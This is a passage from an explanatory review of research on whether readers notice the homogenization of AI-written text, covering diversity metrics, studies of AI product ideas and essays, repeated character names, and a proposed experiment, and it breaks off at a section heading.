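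Tevet and Berant found the reverse when they varied a model's temperature instead. Counts of distinct word sequences correlated more strongly with temperature (0.76 to 0.91) than readers' ratings did (0.69 to 0.81). They concluded that temperature mostly changes wording rather than content. A developer who raises the temperature and reports a better diversity score may therefore have improved the output less than readers would expect from the score.

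### Unusual wording and creative wording

Researchers also use rare word sequences (n-grams) to measure originality, usually by checking how often a text's sequences occur in a very large collection of other texts. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, asked 26 professional writers to judge whether rare wording is also creative. The writers read short passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and passages that AI models had written from summaries of them. They judged whether selected expressions made sense alone, made sense in context and were novel. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

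Of the judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty, the writers found about 9% creative. In one example, GPT-5 described a person praying "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs." The wording is very rare, but a writer marked it as not making sense in context. The human-written line "Even when you're here, you're not here" consists of common word sequences, but a writer judged it creative for conveying the narrator's emotional distance.

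The 91% should be compared with a baseline, however, because the writers marked only about 7% of all the selected expressions as novel. Most expressions would therefore have failed the test regardless of their wording. N-gram novelty did help predict creativity, since each standard deviation increase nearly doubled the odds of a creative judgment. But about a quarter of the expressions judged creative had below-average n-gram novelty.

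In passages by two open models from the OLMo family, expressions with rarer wording were also less likely to make sense in context, while in human passages there was no such relationship. As described earlier, stories by the Think version of Olmo 3 gained distinct word sequences while their meanings converged. Readers would not necessarily find those stories fresher, because some of the new sequences may simply be odd. Saakyan and colleagues studied the creativity of single expressions, though, and did not ask the writers whether any texts were alike.

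### Ratings of pairs and impressions of a collection

Most claims about homogenization concern hundreds or thousands of texts, but the human evidence here comes from pairs of responses or sets of five to ten. Tevet and Berant found a sign that judging a set differs from judging its pairs. For Reddit replies at varying temperatures, readers' ratings of a whole set followed the temperature more closely (0.81) than the average of their ratings for every pair in it (0.74). People may notice a pattern in a set that averaging over pairs hides, as with the rivers. But people in pilot tests also gave badly written sets low diversity ratings, even when the responses varied.

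Jiang's group used pools of 50 responses per model, far more than the ten or so that people can judge at once. A metric might match readers' ratings of pairs reasonably well and still poorly predict what someone would notice after months of reading one model's answers. Schaeffer and colleagues propose collecting human similarity judgments on matched sets of responses to real requests, then setting metric thresholds to fit those judgments. They consider the 0.8 threshold a convention that nobody has checked against readers in this way.

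Such a test would also need human responses, which are hard to collect. All 90 pairs in Qiu's annotation study consisted of AI responses. In a pilot, Schaeffer and colleagues paid online workers to answer three prompts, but suspected that most of the submissions were AI-generated and did not use them.

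## Whether the lost variety was worth having

Even a metric that matched readers' judgments of similarity perfectly would count a nonsensical answer as variety, because nonsense differs from the other answers. Base models ramble and make errors in many different ways, and alignment training removes much of that. One view is therefore that a falling diversity score can be harmless or even a sign of improvement. Karouzos and colleagues associate this "just quality control" argument with a 2025 paper by Lake, Choi and Durrett. The opposing view is that alignment training removes good ideas along with the bad ones.

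Removing bad answers can lower the diversity score, as an invented example shows. Someone asks a base model ten times how to keep food cold at a picnic. Six answers are sensible and different, such as freezing the water bottles or standing the drinks in a stream, and each pair of them has an embedding similarity of 0.5. The other four are a soup recipe, a website menu, a hotel complaint and a string of random words, each with a similarity of 0.1 to every other answer. The mean similarity is (15 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.1) / 45, or 0.23, so diversity, which is one minus the mean similarity, is 0.77. Training then replaces the four useless answers with sensible ones that also have a similarity of 0.5 to every other answer. Diversity falls to 0.50, but the user now has ten usable ideas instead of six.

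The same score could also occur with a real loss of variety. The trained model could give only two ideas, five times each in slightly different words, and the mean similarity would again be 0.5 if pairs of answers with the same idea scored 0.9 and pairs with different ideas scored 0.18.

### Counting variety only among good answers

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure, "effective semantic diversity", that gives no credit for bad outputs. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified little more than the input format, and drew 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs. If 20 of the 32 programs were valid and 12 of those behaved differently from one another,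 with the rest duplicating them, the score would be 12/32, or 0.375.

Preference-tuned models scored higher on this measure than base models or models that had only gone through SFT, although they scored lower on an embedding-based diversity metric. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive than the SFT models'. The preference-tuned models scored higher overall because many more of their programs were valid.

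The right comparison depends on how the model is used. A developer who samples 32 programs and keeps the distinct working ones is better off with the preference-tuned model. Someone who asks a chatbot once, and tries again if the answer is broken, ends up with a valid answer from either model, but the preference-tuned model's valid answers were more alike. Homogenization across many users is closer to the second case.

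For fiction, Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge stories written to 100 prompts, and computed the distance between two stories as

$$d(g, g') = V(g)\,V(g')\,\bigl(1 - \text{Sim}(g, g')\bigr)$$

where V is a story's quality and Sim is the similarity of the two stories, both from 0 to 1. Preference-tuned models again scored higher than base models. Without the quality terms, the same judge found their stories much less varied. The multiplication can produce this reversal by itself. If quality rises from 0.4 to 0.8 while the unweighted distance halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the score doubles, from 0.128 to 0.256. The fiction result therefore shows that preference-tuned models write better stories, but not that their good stories are varied.

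Karouzos and colleagues tested the quality-control argument more directly on tasks with checkable answers. They compared the drop in diversity across all 16 responses to a request with the drop among only the correct ones. If the lost variety consisted only of errors, the drop among correct responses would be zero. It was 83% as large as the overall drop on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% as large on mathematics, 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Quality control therefore explains nearly all the loss on the second programming test but very little on the instruction-following test.

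Fiction has no correct answers, so it doesn't allow this calculation. In comparisons judged by a language model, stories by the fully trained Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 won against the base model's more than 97% of the time. But the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for those versions. The RL-Zero version kept nearly all the variety, and its stories won only about half the time.

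*The Alignment Tax* (2026) argues that the lost answers had value. On 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base version of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers out of ten, and the aligned version gave 3.58. An inspection found the base model's answers factually meaningful, not random text. This is weak evidence of lost knowledge, because the count grouped answers by shared word pairs and could treat two phrasings of one fact as different answers. An answer to a question about a misconception can also be meaningful but false.

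### Product ideas that people would buy

A less varied set can also contain better ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas that MBA students proposed in 2021 with 200 generated by a 2023 version of GPT-4. All were physical products for college students, costing at most about $50. For half of the AI ideas, the prompt included six student ideas that had done well in the past. College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, giving about 20 ratings per idea.

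Average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas, 46.4% for GPT-4's, and 49.3% for the ideas GPT-4 wrote after seeing examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas, so an AI idea was seven times as likely as a student's to rank in the top tenth. The AI ideas were more alike, with a mean similarity of 0.414 without examples and 0.428 with them, compared with 0.221 for the students. One similar pair was a book holder and a laptop riser, both adjustable stands for more comfortable reading.

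Differences in writing style don't explain these results. When GPT-4 rewrote the student ideas in its own style, purchase intent hardly changed. When another model rewrote all 400 ideas in one style, 80% to 90% of the gap in similarity remained.

Diversity is usually valued in innovation because a company needs one excellent idea, and a wider search is more likely to find it. Here the wider search had no such advantage. Purchase intent varied about as much within the AI pools as among the student ideas. The AI ideas also scored higher throughout the range, by 10.6 points at the 5th percentile, 5.8 at the median and 8.0 at the 90th, so GPT-4's lead came from more than avoiding bad ideas.

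Another panel rated the AI ideas slightly less novel than the students' ideas, at about 36% compared with 40.6%. Terwiesch and colleagues then split all 400 ideas at the median on both ratings.

| Purchase intent | Novelty | Student ideas | AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 48 | 48 |
| High | Low | 30 | 74 |
| Low | High | 69 | 34 |
| Low | Low | 53 | 44 |

The students and GPT-4 tied on ideas that were both novel and appealing. The extra novelty in the students' set came from ideas that fewer people wanted to buy. Student ideas that differed more from the nearest AI idea also had lower purchase intent, with a correlation of about −0.28. These results suggest that the lost variety was worth little.

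But purchase intent is only a forecast about products that nobody has made, and AI research ideas lost their lead in ratings once researchers carried them out. The 35 top AI ideas could also include several versions of the same product.

Ordinary chatbot use may narrow ideas further than this experiment did. Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o, a later model, generate each idea in a separate session, as a hundred separate users might. Diversity fell to 0.452, compared with 0.679 when the model listed many ideas together and 0.773 for the students. Giving the model a different student persona in each session and asking for a list of ideas each time raised diversity to 0.757. These tests measured only diversity, so they don't show whether the added ideas were any good.

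### Tasks that call for the same answer

Sometimes variety has no value. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sorted requests into eight types by which differences between answers would matter to a user. A model should always give the same answer when asked for the largest Spanish-speaking country, but it can vary the country when asked to name any Spanish-speaking one. Answers to a mathematics problem can use different methods but should reach the same result, riddles can differ in their creative elements, and gift advice can reflect different points of view.

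Jain and colleagues checked their definitions of meaningful difference with 22 annotators, who labeled 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as the same or different. Half the annotators decided for themselves what counted as a meaningful difference, and half received the definition for that type of request. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions largely matched what people already considered meaningful.

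Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the unguided group's votes overall, but at only 0.43 for questions with a single correct answer, where two responses can phrase the same fact differently. Language models that applied the definitions reached 0.90 to 0.94. They had no advantage for creative writing, where they ranged from 0.67 to 0.87 and embeddings reached 0.79. Annotators also agreed least about creative writing, giving the same label 74% of the time.

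Asking for variety in general can therefore make answers worse. When Jain and colleagues used existing prompts that ask for diverse answers, models gave about two different answers to questions that have only one. Prompts that named the right kind of variety for the task avoided this in the three commercial models. But sameness is useful only when the shared answer is right. Karouzos and colleagues found that, for every model, the most common of 16 answers on TruthfulQA was less accurate than the single most likely answer, because the models tended to converge on the misconception.

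Jain and colleagues also question whether more variety has to mean lower quality. Prompting GPT-4o for variety lowered its scores from a reward model, but hardly lowered its scores on checklists written for each request. This suggests that a model can recover some lost variety without bringing back the bad answers. However, language models scored the checklists on a five-point scale whose top two grades were "good" and "very good," so a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed.

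### Human ideas where AI has few

Comparisons of whole groups, such as students and GPT-4, can't show whether the particular ideas that AI leaves out are poor. *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, October 2026), from the same team as the admissions essay study, tried to answer this by examining individual responses. It looked for human responses in "blind spots," regions that AI responses to the same prompt rarely cover, and tested whether they were worse than other human responses.

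Their score, Expansion of Divergent Generative Expression (EDGE), has two parts. Outlyingness measures how far a response lies from any dense cluster of responses, and ambiguity measures how poorly it fits any single cluster. When people list uses for a brick, many answers cluster around building things or weighing things down. Grinding the brick into dye is far from both clusters, while stacking bricks for a giant game of Jenga falls between them.

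To compute EDGE, Moon and colleagues split longer texts into sentences and embedded each sentence with three different models. One clustering method gave the outlyingness O. Another gave each sentence a degree of membership u, between 0 and 1, in every cluster, and ambiguity is one minus the highest of these. A sentence that belongs 0.9 to one cluster has an ambiguity of 0.1, and one split evenly between two clusters has 0.5. After averaging over the sentences of a response and standardizing each part (written z), they computed

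$$\text{EDGE} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{m=1}^{3}\Bigl[z(O_m) + z\bigl(1 - \max_k u_{mk}\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where m is the embedding model and k the cluster. To find the blind spots, they placed each human response alone among 120 AI responses to the same prompt and calculated its EDGE there, then repeated this with ten different AI samples. A high score means that AI seldom produces anything similar.

They applied the method to three tasks, with GPT-5 mini supplying the AI responses:

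- **Admissions essays.** The 8,685 essays came from students who had enrolled at three American universities and had applied by 2022, before ChatGPT.
- **Unusual uses.** 241 people listed unusual uses for a brick or a knife, and nearly all did both.
- **Advice.** 1,018 undergraduates suggested what a student should do about a friend and roommate who steals from the pizzeria where both work.

When Moon and colleagues scored human and AI responses together, the human responses averaged about one standard unit higher on all three tasks (0.99 to 1.30). They then tested whether human responses further into the blind spots did worse. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changed when EDGE rose by one standard deviation.

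| Task | Outcome | Source of the score | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Creativity | Model trained on expert ratings | 0.33 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| Essays | Author's SAT score | University records | 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Essays | Author's college grades | University records | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Unusual uses | Originality | People | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| Unusual uses | Originality | Model | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.10 |
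| Advice | Originality | People | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Advice | Originality | Model | 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Advice | Quality | People | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.08 |
| Advice | Effectiveness | Model | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.11 |

Five of the nine outcomes were clearly better in the blind spots, and the other four were about the same. Moon and colleagues decided in advance that a slope of −0.10 would be the smallest decline that mattered, and all nine intervals lie above it.

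Comparing people with a pool of 66 language models gave a similar result. People gave higher originality ratings to uses for a brick that this pool seldom produced, with a slope of 0.17. This is some evidence that the blind spots are not unique to GPT-5 mini.

The positive results are about originality or the author, though. Unusual advice seemed more original, but neither people nor the model rated it better or worse as advice. Some link with originality is also expected, since an answer far from the usual ones is original almost by definition. The link with college grades accounts for only about a quarter of one percent of the variation. Only three of the nine outcomes are ratings by people, and two of those have almost no link with unusualness.

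### Unusual AI responses did not score higher

Moon and colleagues also tested whether higher EDGE was associated with higher creativity scores in AI responses, using the same automatic scorer for human and AI texts. This time they measured EDGE among human and AI responses together. In human responses, the slope relating EDGE to creativity scores was 0.67 for essays, 0.45 for unusual uses and 0.54 for advice. In AI responses, it was 0.05, −0.11 and 0.11, respectively.

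They attribute the difference to their earlier finding that varied wording usually accompanies unusual ideas in human writing but not in AI writing. If scorers reward the wording, an AI essay can score highly even when it sits in the middle of a cluster of similar essays.

Two features of the measurement may have contributed. The essay scorer was trained on expert ratings of 370 essays written before ChatGPT, and its correlation of 0.82 with experts was also measured on essays from that period. Nobody has shown that it judges AI essays as experts would. AI responses are also similar to one another, so random error probably makes up a larger share of the differences in their EDGE scores, and error in a predictor flattens the slope. If the true EDGE scores of human essays had a variance of 1 and the error had a variance of 0.1, the slope would shrink by 9%. If the true variance among AI essays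 were only 0.1, the same error would halve the slope.

Error alone would have to be very large to reduce 0.67 to 0.05, and it can't turn a positive slope negative, as happened with the unusual uses. The weaker link is therefore probably real, at least for automatic scorers. People rated only the human responses, so the study can't show whether human readers would also rate AI responses highly regardless of how unusual their ideas are.

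### What correlations among human responses can show

The results count against the strongest version of the quality-control argument. If AI avoided certain regions because the ideas there were bad, human responses in those regions should have done worse than other human responses, but in these three tasks they didn't.

That test compares human responses only with each other. Suppose human advice close to the AI's averages 4 out of 7 for quality, human advice far from it also averages 4, and the AI's own advice averages 5. The slope among the human responses is zero, so the unusual advice passes the test, yet replacing it with AI advice would raise the average. Showing that something valuable was lost requires scoring the human ideas in the blind spots against the AI ideas that would replace them.

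The average slope could also be near zero if unusual ideas included both the best and the worst, but someone who needs a single excellent idea would care only about the best. The product study did look at the top of the range, where AI led.

Another weakness of the essay results is that they leave out unsuccessful applicants. If admissions officers disliked unusual essays, students who got in with one probably had stronger test scores to compensate, which would link unusual essays to high SAT scores even if no link existed among all applicants. If the officers liked unusual essays, the true link could be stronger than 0.10. Either way, SAT scores measure the student's ability, which doesn't change when the student lets AI write a more ordinary essay.

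These correlations also cannot show what people stop thinking of when they use AI. In the closest comparison, people who used GPT-4 to come up with unusual uses for a fork had lower EDGE scores than people who worked alone. But Moon and colleagues recruited the two groups separately and gave them different amounts of time, so AI may not account for the whole gap.

The product study remains the main conflicting result. Its correlation of −0.28 between distance from AI and purchase intent is nearly three times the decline that Moon and colleagues set as their limit. The two studies measured distance differently, but the difference in outcome measures probably matters more. Products tend to score higher on purchase intent when many people can already imagine using them, whereas originality ratings tend to be higher for rare ideas. In the advice task, which came closest to measuring usefulness,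 the unusual human responses were neither better nor worse.

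## Why the studies give different answers

Purchase intent and originality ratings led to different verdicts on unusual ideas because people were answering different questions. Studies of whether readers perceive homogenization also differ in the questions readers answer, how many texts each reader sees, who the readers are, and whether they compare meaning, form or a recurring detail. The table compares nine of these studies on these points.

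| Study | Texts per reader | Question | Readers | Compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D K and Hatzel | Three on one prompt | Which story is closer? | Paid annotators | Theme, events, outcome | Annotators matched AI stories with one another |
| Rettberg and Wigers | 200 or more | What recurs? | A literary scholar | Plot | Sameness clear after about ten stories |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two on one request | How alike? | Eight annotators | Meaning and form, separately | Ratings followed embeddings only in part |
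| Solati Dehkordi and Lampos | Five on one prompt | How diverse is the set? | Three evaluators | Left open | Ranking broadly matched the metrics |
| Russell and colleagues | Up to 300, one at a time | Person or AI? | Frequent AI users | Mostly wording and structure | Readers knew the style but mostly missed the repeated names |
| Doshi and Hauser | Six, one at a time | How novel? | General readers | Nothing directly | Higher ratings for AI-assisted stories |
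| Si and colleagues | About four | How novel? | Researchers in the field | Each idea with published work | Higher ratings for AI ideas |
| Moon and colleagues | Many, considered together | How creative? | People and AI models | Left open | Higher ratings for essays from after ChatGPT |
| *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* | Two at a time | Which names feel more natural? | Three annotators | Names | No significant preference |

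The results divide most clearly by the question readers were asked. In the first four studies, which asked about likeness or variety, readers perceived at least part of what the metrics measured. In the last four, which asked how novel, creative or natural a text was, AI text did as well as the alternative or better. Russell's readers fall in between because they guessed who wrote each text, which requires remembering other texts but not judging how alike they are.

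The number of texts explains less than the question raters were asked. Three stories were enough for D K and Hatzel's annotators to notice the similarity, while many essays did not lower the creativity scores that Moon's raters gave. But the two factors are hard to separate, because a question about similarity needs at least two texts, and only Moon's study asked about creativity using a large set.

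Expertise seems to help with the particular comparison a reader has practiced. Si's researchers knew the published literature but had no reason to know the AI's other proposals. Only Russell and colleagues gave the same articles to experienced and inexperienced readers. Readers may gain some of that experience quickly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants tended to assume that the more readable text in a pair was the human one, though they found the human text easier to read only about 30% of the time. Those who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption.

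D K and Hatzel's results appear to conflict with those of Qiu's group mainly because the readers compared different things. D K and Hatzel compared plots and included human stories as a baseline. Qiu's group used only pairs of AI responses, and the main dispute was whether different models are becoming more alike. AI stories can resemble one another more than human stories do even if embeddings overstate how far models have converged.

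### Alike when compared, creative when rated

The results of D K and Hatzel and of Moon and colleagues are harder to reconcile. If readers noticed sameness whenever they saw several texts, and rated the texts lower for it, Moon's raters should not have preferred the later essays.

Sameness can lower a creativity score only if the rater notices that the essays share ideas and holds this against each of them. Suppose ten applicants write about learning patience in a grandparent's garden, each in fresh and varied language. Someone choosing the two most similar essays from a larger pile would probably pick two of these. Someone scoring each essay for creativity could notice the same overlap and still give all ten a high score, since none of the applicants copied another.

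The studies also gave raters different instructions. D K and Hatzel told annotators to disregard style, while Moon's raters could reward varied wording. Moon's raters did mark down conventional ideas, though, so they noticed some of the loss of diversity.

Essay readers probably also had less repetition to notice than readers of the AI stories. Every AI story in the triplets was entirely AI-written, but the essays from after ChatGPT's release include both AI-influenced and human work. If a quarter of applicants took their ideas from AI, both essays would have AI ideas in only about one pair in sixteen.

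Later results from the same team suggest that creativity scores are a poor guide to shared ideas in AI-assisted text. In their October 2026 study, Moon and colleagues looked at people listing unusual uses for a fork. Among those who worked alone, lists further from the common answers got higher originality scores, with a slope of 0.28. Among those who worked with GPT-4, the slope was −0.02. For a brick, the slope was 0.66 among people and −0.01 across 66 language models. An automatic scorer trained on human ratings produced all these scores. It judged one use at a time, so it could not penalize repetition, as a person who saw the whole set might.

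The two results are compatible if readers can notice shared ideas but don't rate a text lower because of them. Neither study tested this, because D K and Hatzel did not ask how creative the stories were and Moon's raters did not judge how alike the essays were.

### The chance of meeting Elias twice

A reader can only notice a repeated detail after meeting it at least twice. The name "Elias" appeared in 26.5% of Hamilton and Mimno's stories. If a reader draws n stories independently and a share p of all stories contains the name, the chance of meeting it at least twice is

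$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n - n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

The second term is the chance of never meeting the name, and the third is the chance of meeting it exactly once. P is 0 after one story, about 40% after five (1 − 0.215 − 0.387), and about 79% after ten (1 − 0.046 − 0.166). It passes 50% at about six stories.

Doshi and Hauser's evaluators each read six stories, only about four of which came from writers with access to AI. Even if a plot device had been as common in those four as the name Elias is in AI fiction, an evaluator would have had only a 29% chance of seeing it twice.

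The stories a reader sees are not independent draws, because most people use one or two models and each model favors different names. Hamilton and Mimno report that the name appears 10,752 times per million words for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 899 for GPT-5.4 Mini, 893 for Olmo and 9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The shares in the next table are estimates from these rates. They account for the models' different story lengths and assume that stories containing the name use it equally often, whichever model wrote them.

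| Reader's only model | Estimated share of stories with "Elias" | Met twice after five stories | Met twice after ten stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 80% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 19% | 24% | 59% |
| Olmo 7B | 7% | 4% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 0.1% | About 0% | About 0% |
| Average of the four readers | 26.5% | 32% | 44% |

Readers who stick to one model are more likely, on average, to meet Elias twice early on. After two stories, the four readers' average chance is 17%, compared with 7% for independent draws. After ten stories, their average is much lower than the 79% for independent draws, because the Gemini reader is certain to have met Elias twice and the Claude reader almost certainly hasn't. But the Claude reader has about an 88% chance of seeing the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret" at least twice in five stories, since 56% of Claude's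 stories had it. So two people could both complain that AI stories are all the same while thinking of different details.

The calculation so far also assumes the bare request for a story. With the fuller prompt in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 21% to 23% of a model's characters still had its most common name, and the stories averaged about 1.3 characters with proper names. If we count one named character per story, a reader who uses only one model would have about a 30% chance of seeing its most common name at least twice in five stories, and about a 68% chance in ten.

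Requests from actual users may lower the odds much further. At the 2.6% rate Hamilton and Mimno found for their eleven words in stories from real ChatGPT conversations, a reader has less than a 3% chance of two encounters after ten stories and reaches an even chance only after about 65. Newer models may have a higher rate, but the same reader could miss the repetition in a dozen stories written to detailed requests and notice it immediately in a dozen written to the prompt "Write a story."

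Readers who see a detail twice don't always notice the repetition. Each of the five expert readers in Russell's study had almost certainly seen the name Emily or Sarah many times in the AI articles, but only one mentioned the names. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of readers who notice a repeated detail, and the true share may be far lower.

An experiment could measure that share by varying how many AI texts people read and then asking whether the texts seemed alike. A limited search of papers from 2025 onward found none that did this. The closest is *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026), in which participants interpreted a poem with access to one AI reading of it, three, or none. Those who opened more than one wrote better interpretations, but enjoyed the task less and felt less capable. The study did not measure whether the readings seemed alike.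 Many participants also chose not to open the additional readings, which suggests a practical difficulty for such an experiment. One said they avoided them to be sure of not being influenced.

### Readers who saw the overlap on a map

Khan and Wester (2026) took another approach in *Seeing the Hivemind* and built a writing tool that shows readers the repetition directly. It generates 12 responses to a user's prompt, converts them to embeddings and draws a map with a yellow zone where the responses cluster. The user can move a slider to ask for text further from that cluster.

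The tool scores every possible next word with two language models, then subtracts the smaller model's score, multiplied by the slider setting, from the larger model's score. Words that score highly in both models lose the most. The tool also penalizes stock phrases, such as those that recur in the 12 samples, and blocks words that are very unlikely under the larger model. Without this block, the text became incoherent.

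In computer tests on creative writing, text from the tool's strong setting was almost twice as far from the center of the model's usual answers as ordinary output (0.50 compared with 0.27). Khan and Wester then had 16 people, 12 of them daily users of AI, rate responses from two ordinary settings and two settings of the tool, without knowing which was which. Originality averaged 3.40 out of 5 for the strong setting and 2.85 for the standard one. The differences in originality among the four settings were not significant (p = 0.062), but the differences in usefulness and coherence were.

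Sixteen people are too few to rule out a real difference in perceived originality. Participants also saw only one response from each setting per task, so they could not know the model's usual answers, and a response far from those answers might not seem especially original to them.

Only 4 of the 16 participants understood that the yellow zone on the map showed where answers clustered, while 6 thought it marked the best answers. After Khan and Wester explained the map, 10 agreed that AI homogenization is a real concern, and 10 said the study had changed how they think about AI-generated content. One participant asked why anyone would write a story "that 500 other people already did," but also called homogenization a natural outcome rather than a design problem. Another thought good prompting could overcome it.

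With so few participants, the 10 of 16 could plausibly reflect anywhere from about 39% to 82% of similar users. People who have just tried a tool meant to reduce homogenization are also more likely to call homogenization a problem. The result suggests that users may care about the overlap once someone shows it to them, but it is not evidence that they had perceived it in their own reading.

### An experiment that would decide between the answers

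The clearest test would use the same texts for every kind of judgment. Researchers could take 28 detailed story requests that people have sent to chatbots and, for each one, collect ten stories by people and ten by models from several companies, all written to the same instructions. The people would write under supervision, because online workers may submit AI text, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot. Researchers would keep every story, not only the popular ones.

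Four kinds of measurement would follow:

- **Metrics.** Programs would score each set by whole-text embeddings, sentence matching, similarity of plot summaries, and counts of shared names and settings.
- **Single ratings.** Each reader would see one story and rate its originality and its quality separately.
- **Set comparisons.** Readers would see two, five or ten stories on one request, all human or all AI. They would first rate each story's originality, then rate how alike the set is in events, in wording and layout, and in details such as names.
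- **Reading over weeks.** Readers would get one story a day for four weeks, from only people or only AI, with no mention of either. They would rate each story as they went. At the end, they would say what they had noticed, and only then answer questions about repetition.

People tend to confuse quality with variety, so quality needs its own rating. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) gives this confusion as a reason to collect diversity ratings from a language model instead of people. Separate ratings may not be enough, as Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suspected in their study, so researchers could also match human and AI sets on quality before comparing them.

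Different people would do each task, since a question about likeness teaches readers to look for it. Each task would include novices and two kinds of expert, people who write with AI most days and editors who read fiction for a living. The three answers predict different results:

| Task | Readers see the loss | Readers miss it and reward it | Metrics exaggerate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ratings | No clear prediction | AI stories score higher | No clear prediction |
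| Originality with ten stories in view | AI scores fall as the set grows | AI scores stay high | Set size affects human and AI scores equally |
| Likeness of the set | AI sets seem more alike | Little difference, especially among novices | Little difference, even among experts |
| Four weeks of reading | Many readers of AI stories mention repetition unprompted | Few mention it, and ratings hold up | Readers of human stories mention it as often |

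The third and fourth columns both predict that novices will report little sameness, so novices' judgments alone make them hard to tell apart. Careful comparisons of the sets by experts would distinguish them. If experts find the AI sets more alike and novices do not, the loss of diversity is real but hard to perceive. If neither group finds a difference where the metrics do, the metrics are wrong, at least for these stories. The answer could also depend on the type of similarity. Readers might notice repeated plots but overlook repeated names.

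Four weeks is long enough that if readers don't notice a common detail, the result is informative. A name found in 26.5% of stories would have a 99.8% chance of appearing at least twice in 28 stories, but a detail found in 5% would have only a 41% chance. Studying rarer details would require a longer reading period.

The reading itself would be inexpensive. If 40% of AI-story readers and 20% of human-story readers mentioned repetition, about 80 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Novices and one kind of expert, each split between human and AI stories, would make 320 readers. D K and Hatzel paid annotators $1.30 per triplet, which they expected to take four minutes. At that rate, 28 stories of similar length would cost about $12 per reader, or roughly $3,900 in total. Editors would charge more, and the 280 supervised human stories would be an additional cost.

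## Whether homogenization that no single reader notices is a harm

Suppose researchers ran that four-week experiment and found that people enjoyed the AI stories and never mentioned repetition, although experts and metrics agreed that the stories were far more alike than human ones. Someone could accept the whole result and still deny that it describes a problem, by arguing as follows:

1. A loss of variety is a harm only if it makes some reader worse off.
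2. It can affect readers only through the texts they read.
3. Replacing any one of those texts with an AI-assisted one leaves the reader as satisfied as before, or more so.
4. So replacing many of them leaves no reader worse off.
5. So the loss of variety is not a harm.

Premise 3 is the strongest step of the argument and has the most direct support, because it nearly restates what rating experiments such as Doshi and Hauser's found. But those experiments report averages, which can hide unhappy readers. In Dibia's sample of Amazon bestsellers, the book that drew the most accusations of AI authorship still had a 4.1-star rating, although half of its critical reviews raised that suspicion.

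### Writers who lose sales

Premise 1 covers only readers. Writers also have a stake, and Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, tried to measure how AI has affected their sales. They randomly sampled self-published novels in popular genres, such as romance and science fiction, published between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched 14,419 of them to daily Amazon sales. They ran the full text of each book through Pangram, an AI detector. In 20% of the books, it flagged more than a quarter of the passages. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

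These AI-heavy books earned only 11.3% of the revenue from book launches, but their share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Over the same period, the number of books selling in a given quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

That comparison probably exaggerates the decline. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so with the same number of releases every quarter, its catalog would have been 13 times its original size by early 2026, and older books presumably sell less than new ones. A fairer comparison covers only each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. On that measure, books with no detected AI text earned less in 2025 than in 2023 in seven of eight genres. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI text reached latest and least,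 and where revenue per book rose by 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI books caused the decline elsewhere. Other causes remain possible, because the study covers only eight genres and is not an experiment. Revenue per book had also risen in 2024 before it fell.

The study also doesn't show that homogenization caused the losses. Writers would lose sales to many cheap AI novels even if every novel were different, as long as readers bought them instead of human ones. Sameness may make this worse, since readers who want a familiar plot can easily swap one such book for another, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not measure how similar the AI novels were to one another.

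Their nearest measure is overlap with older books. They counted expressions of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a very large sample of the web, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture." These expressions covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-selling AI-heavy books, 37.2% in the 200 top sellers without AI text, and 19.1% in 200 books that had won or been up for literary prizes. AI-heavy bestsellers therefore differ much less from human bestsellers than human bestsellers differ from the prize books. Among AI-heavy bestsellers, books with more overlap also earned more, so buyers evidently did not avoid it.

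Losing customers to a competitor is not usually a wrong, and Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that readers may gain from lower prices and more choice. American copyright law may give the writers' loss more weight, though. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit by authors over AI training, Judge Chhabria suggested that flooding a market with substitutes could decide whether such training is fair use, but noted that there was no evidence of this in the case. The writers' losses are a reason to reject premise 1, but they don't show that readers and writers together are worse off.

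### Applicants who become harder to tell apart

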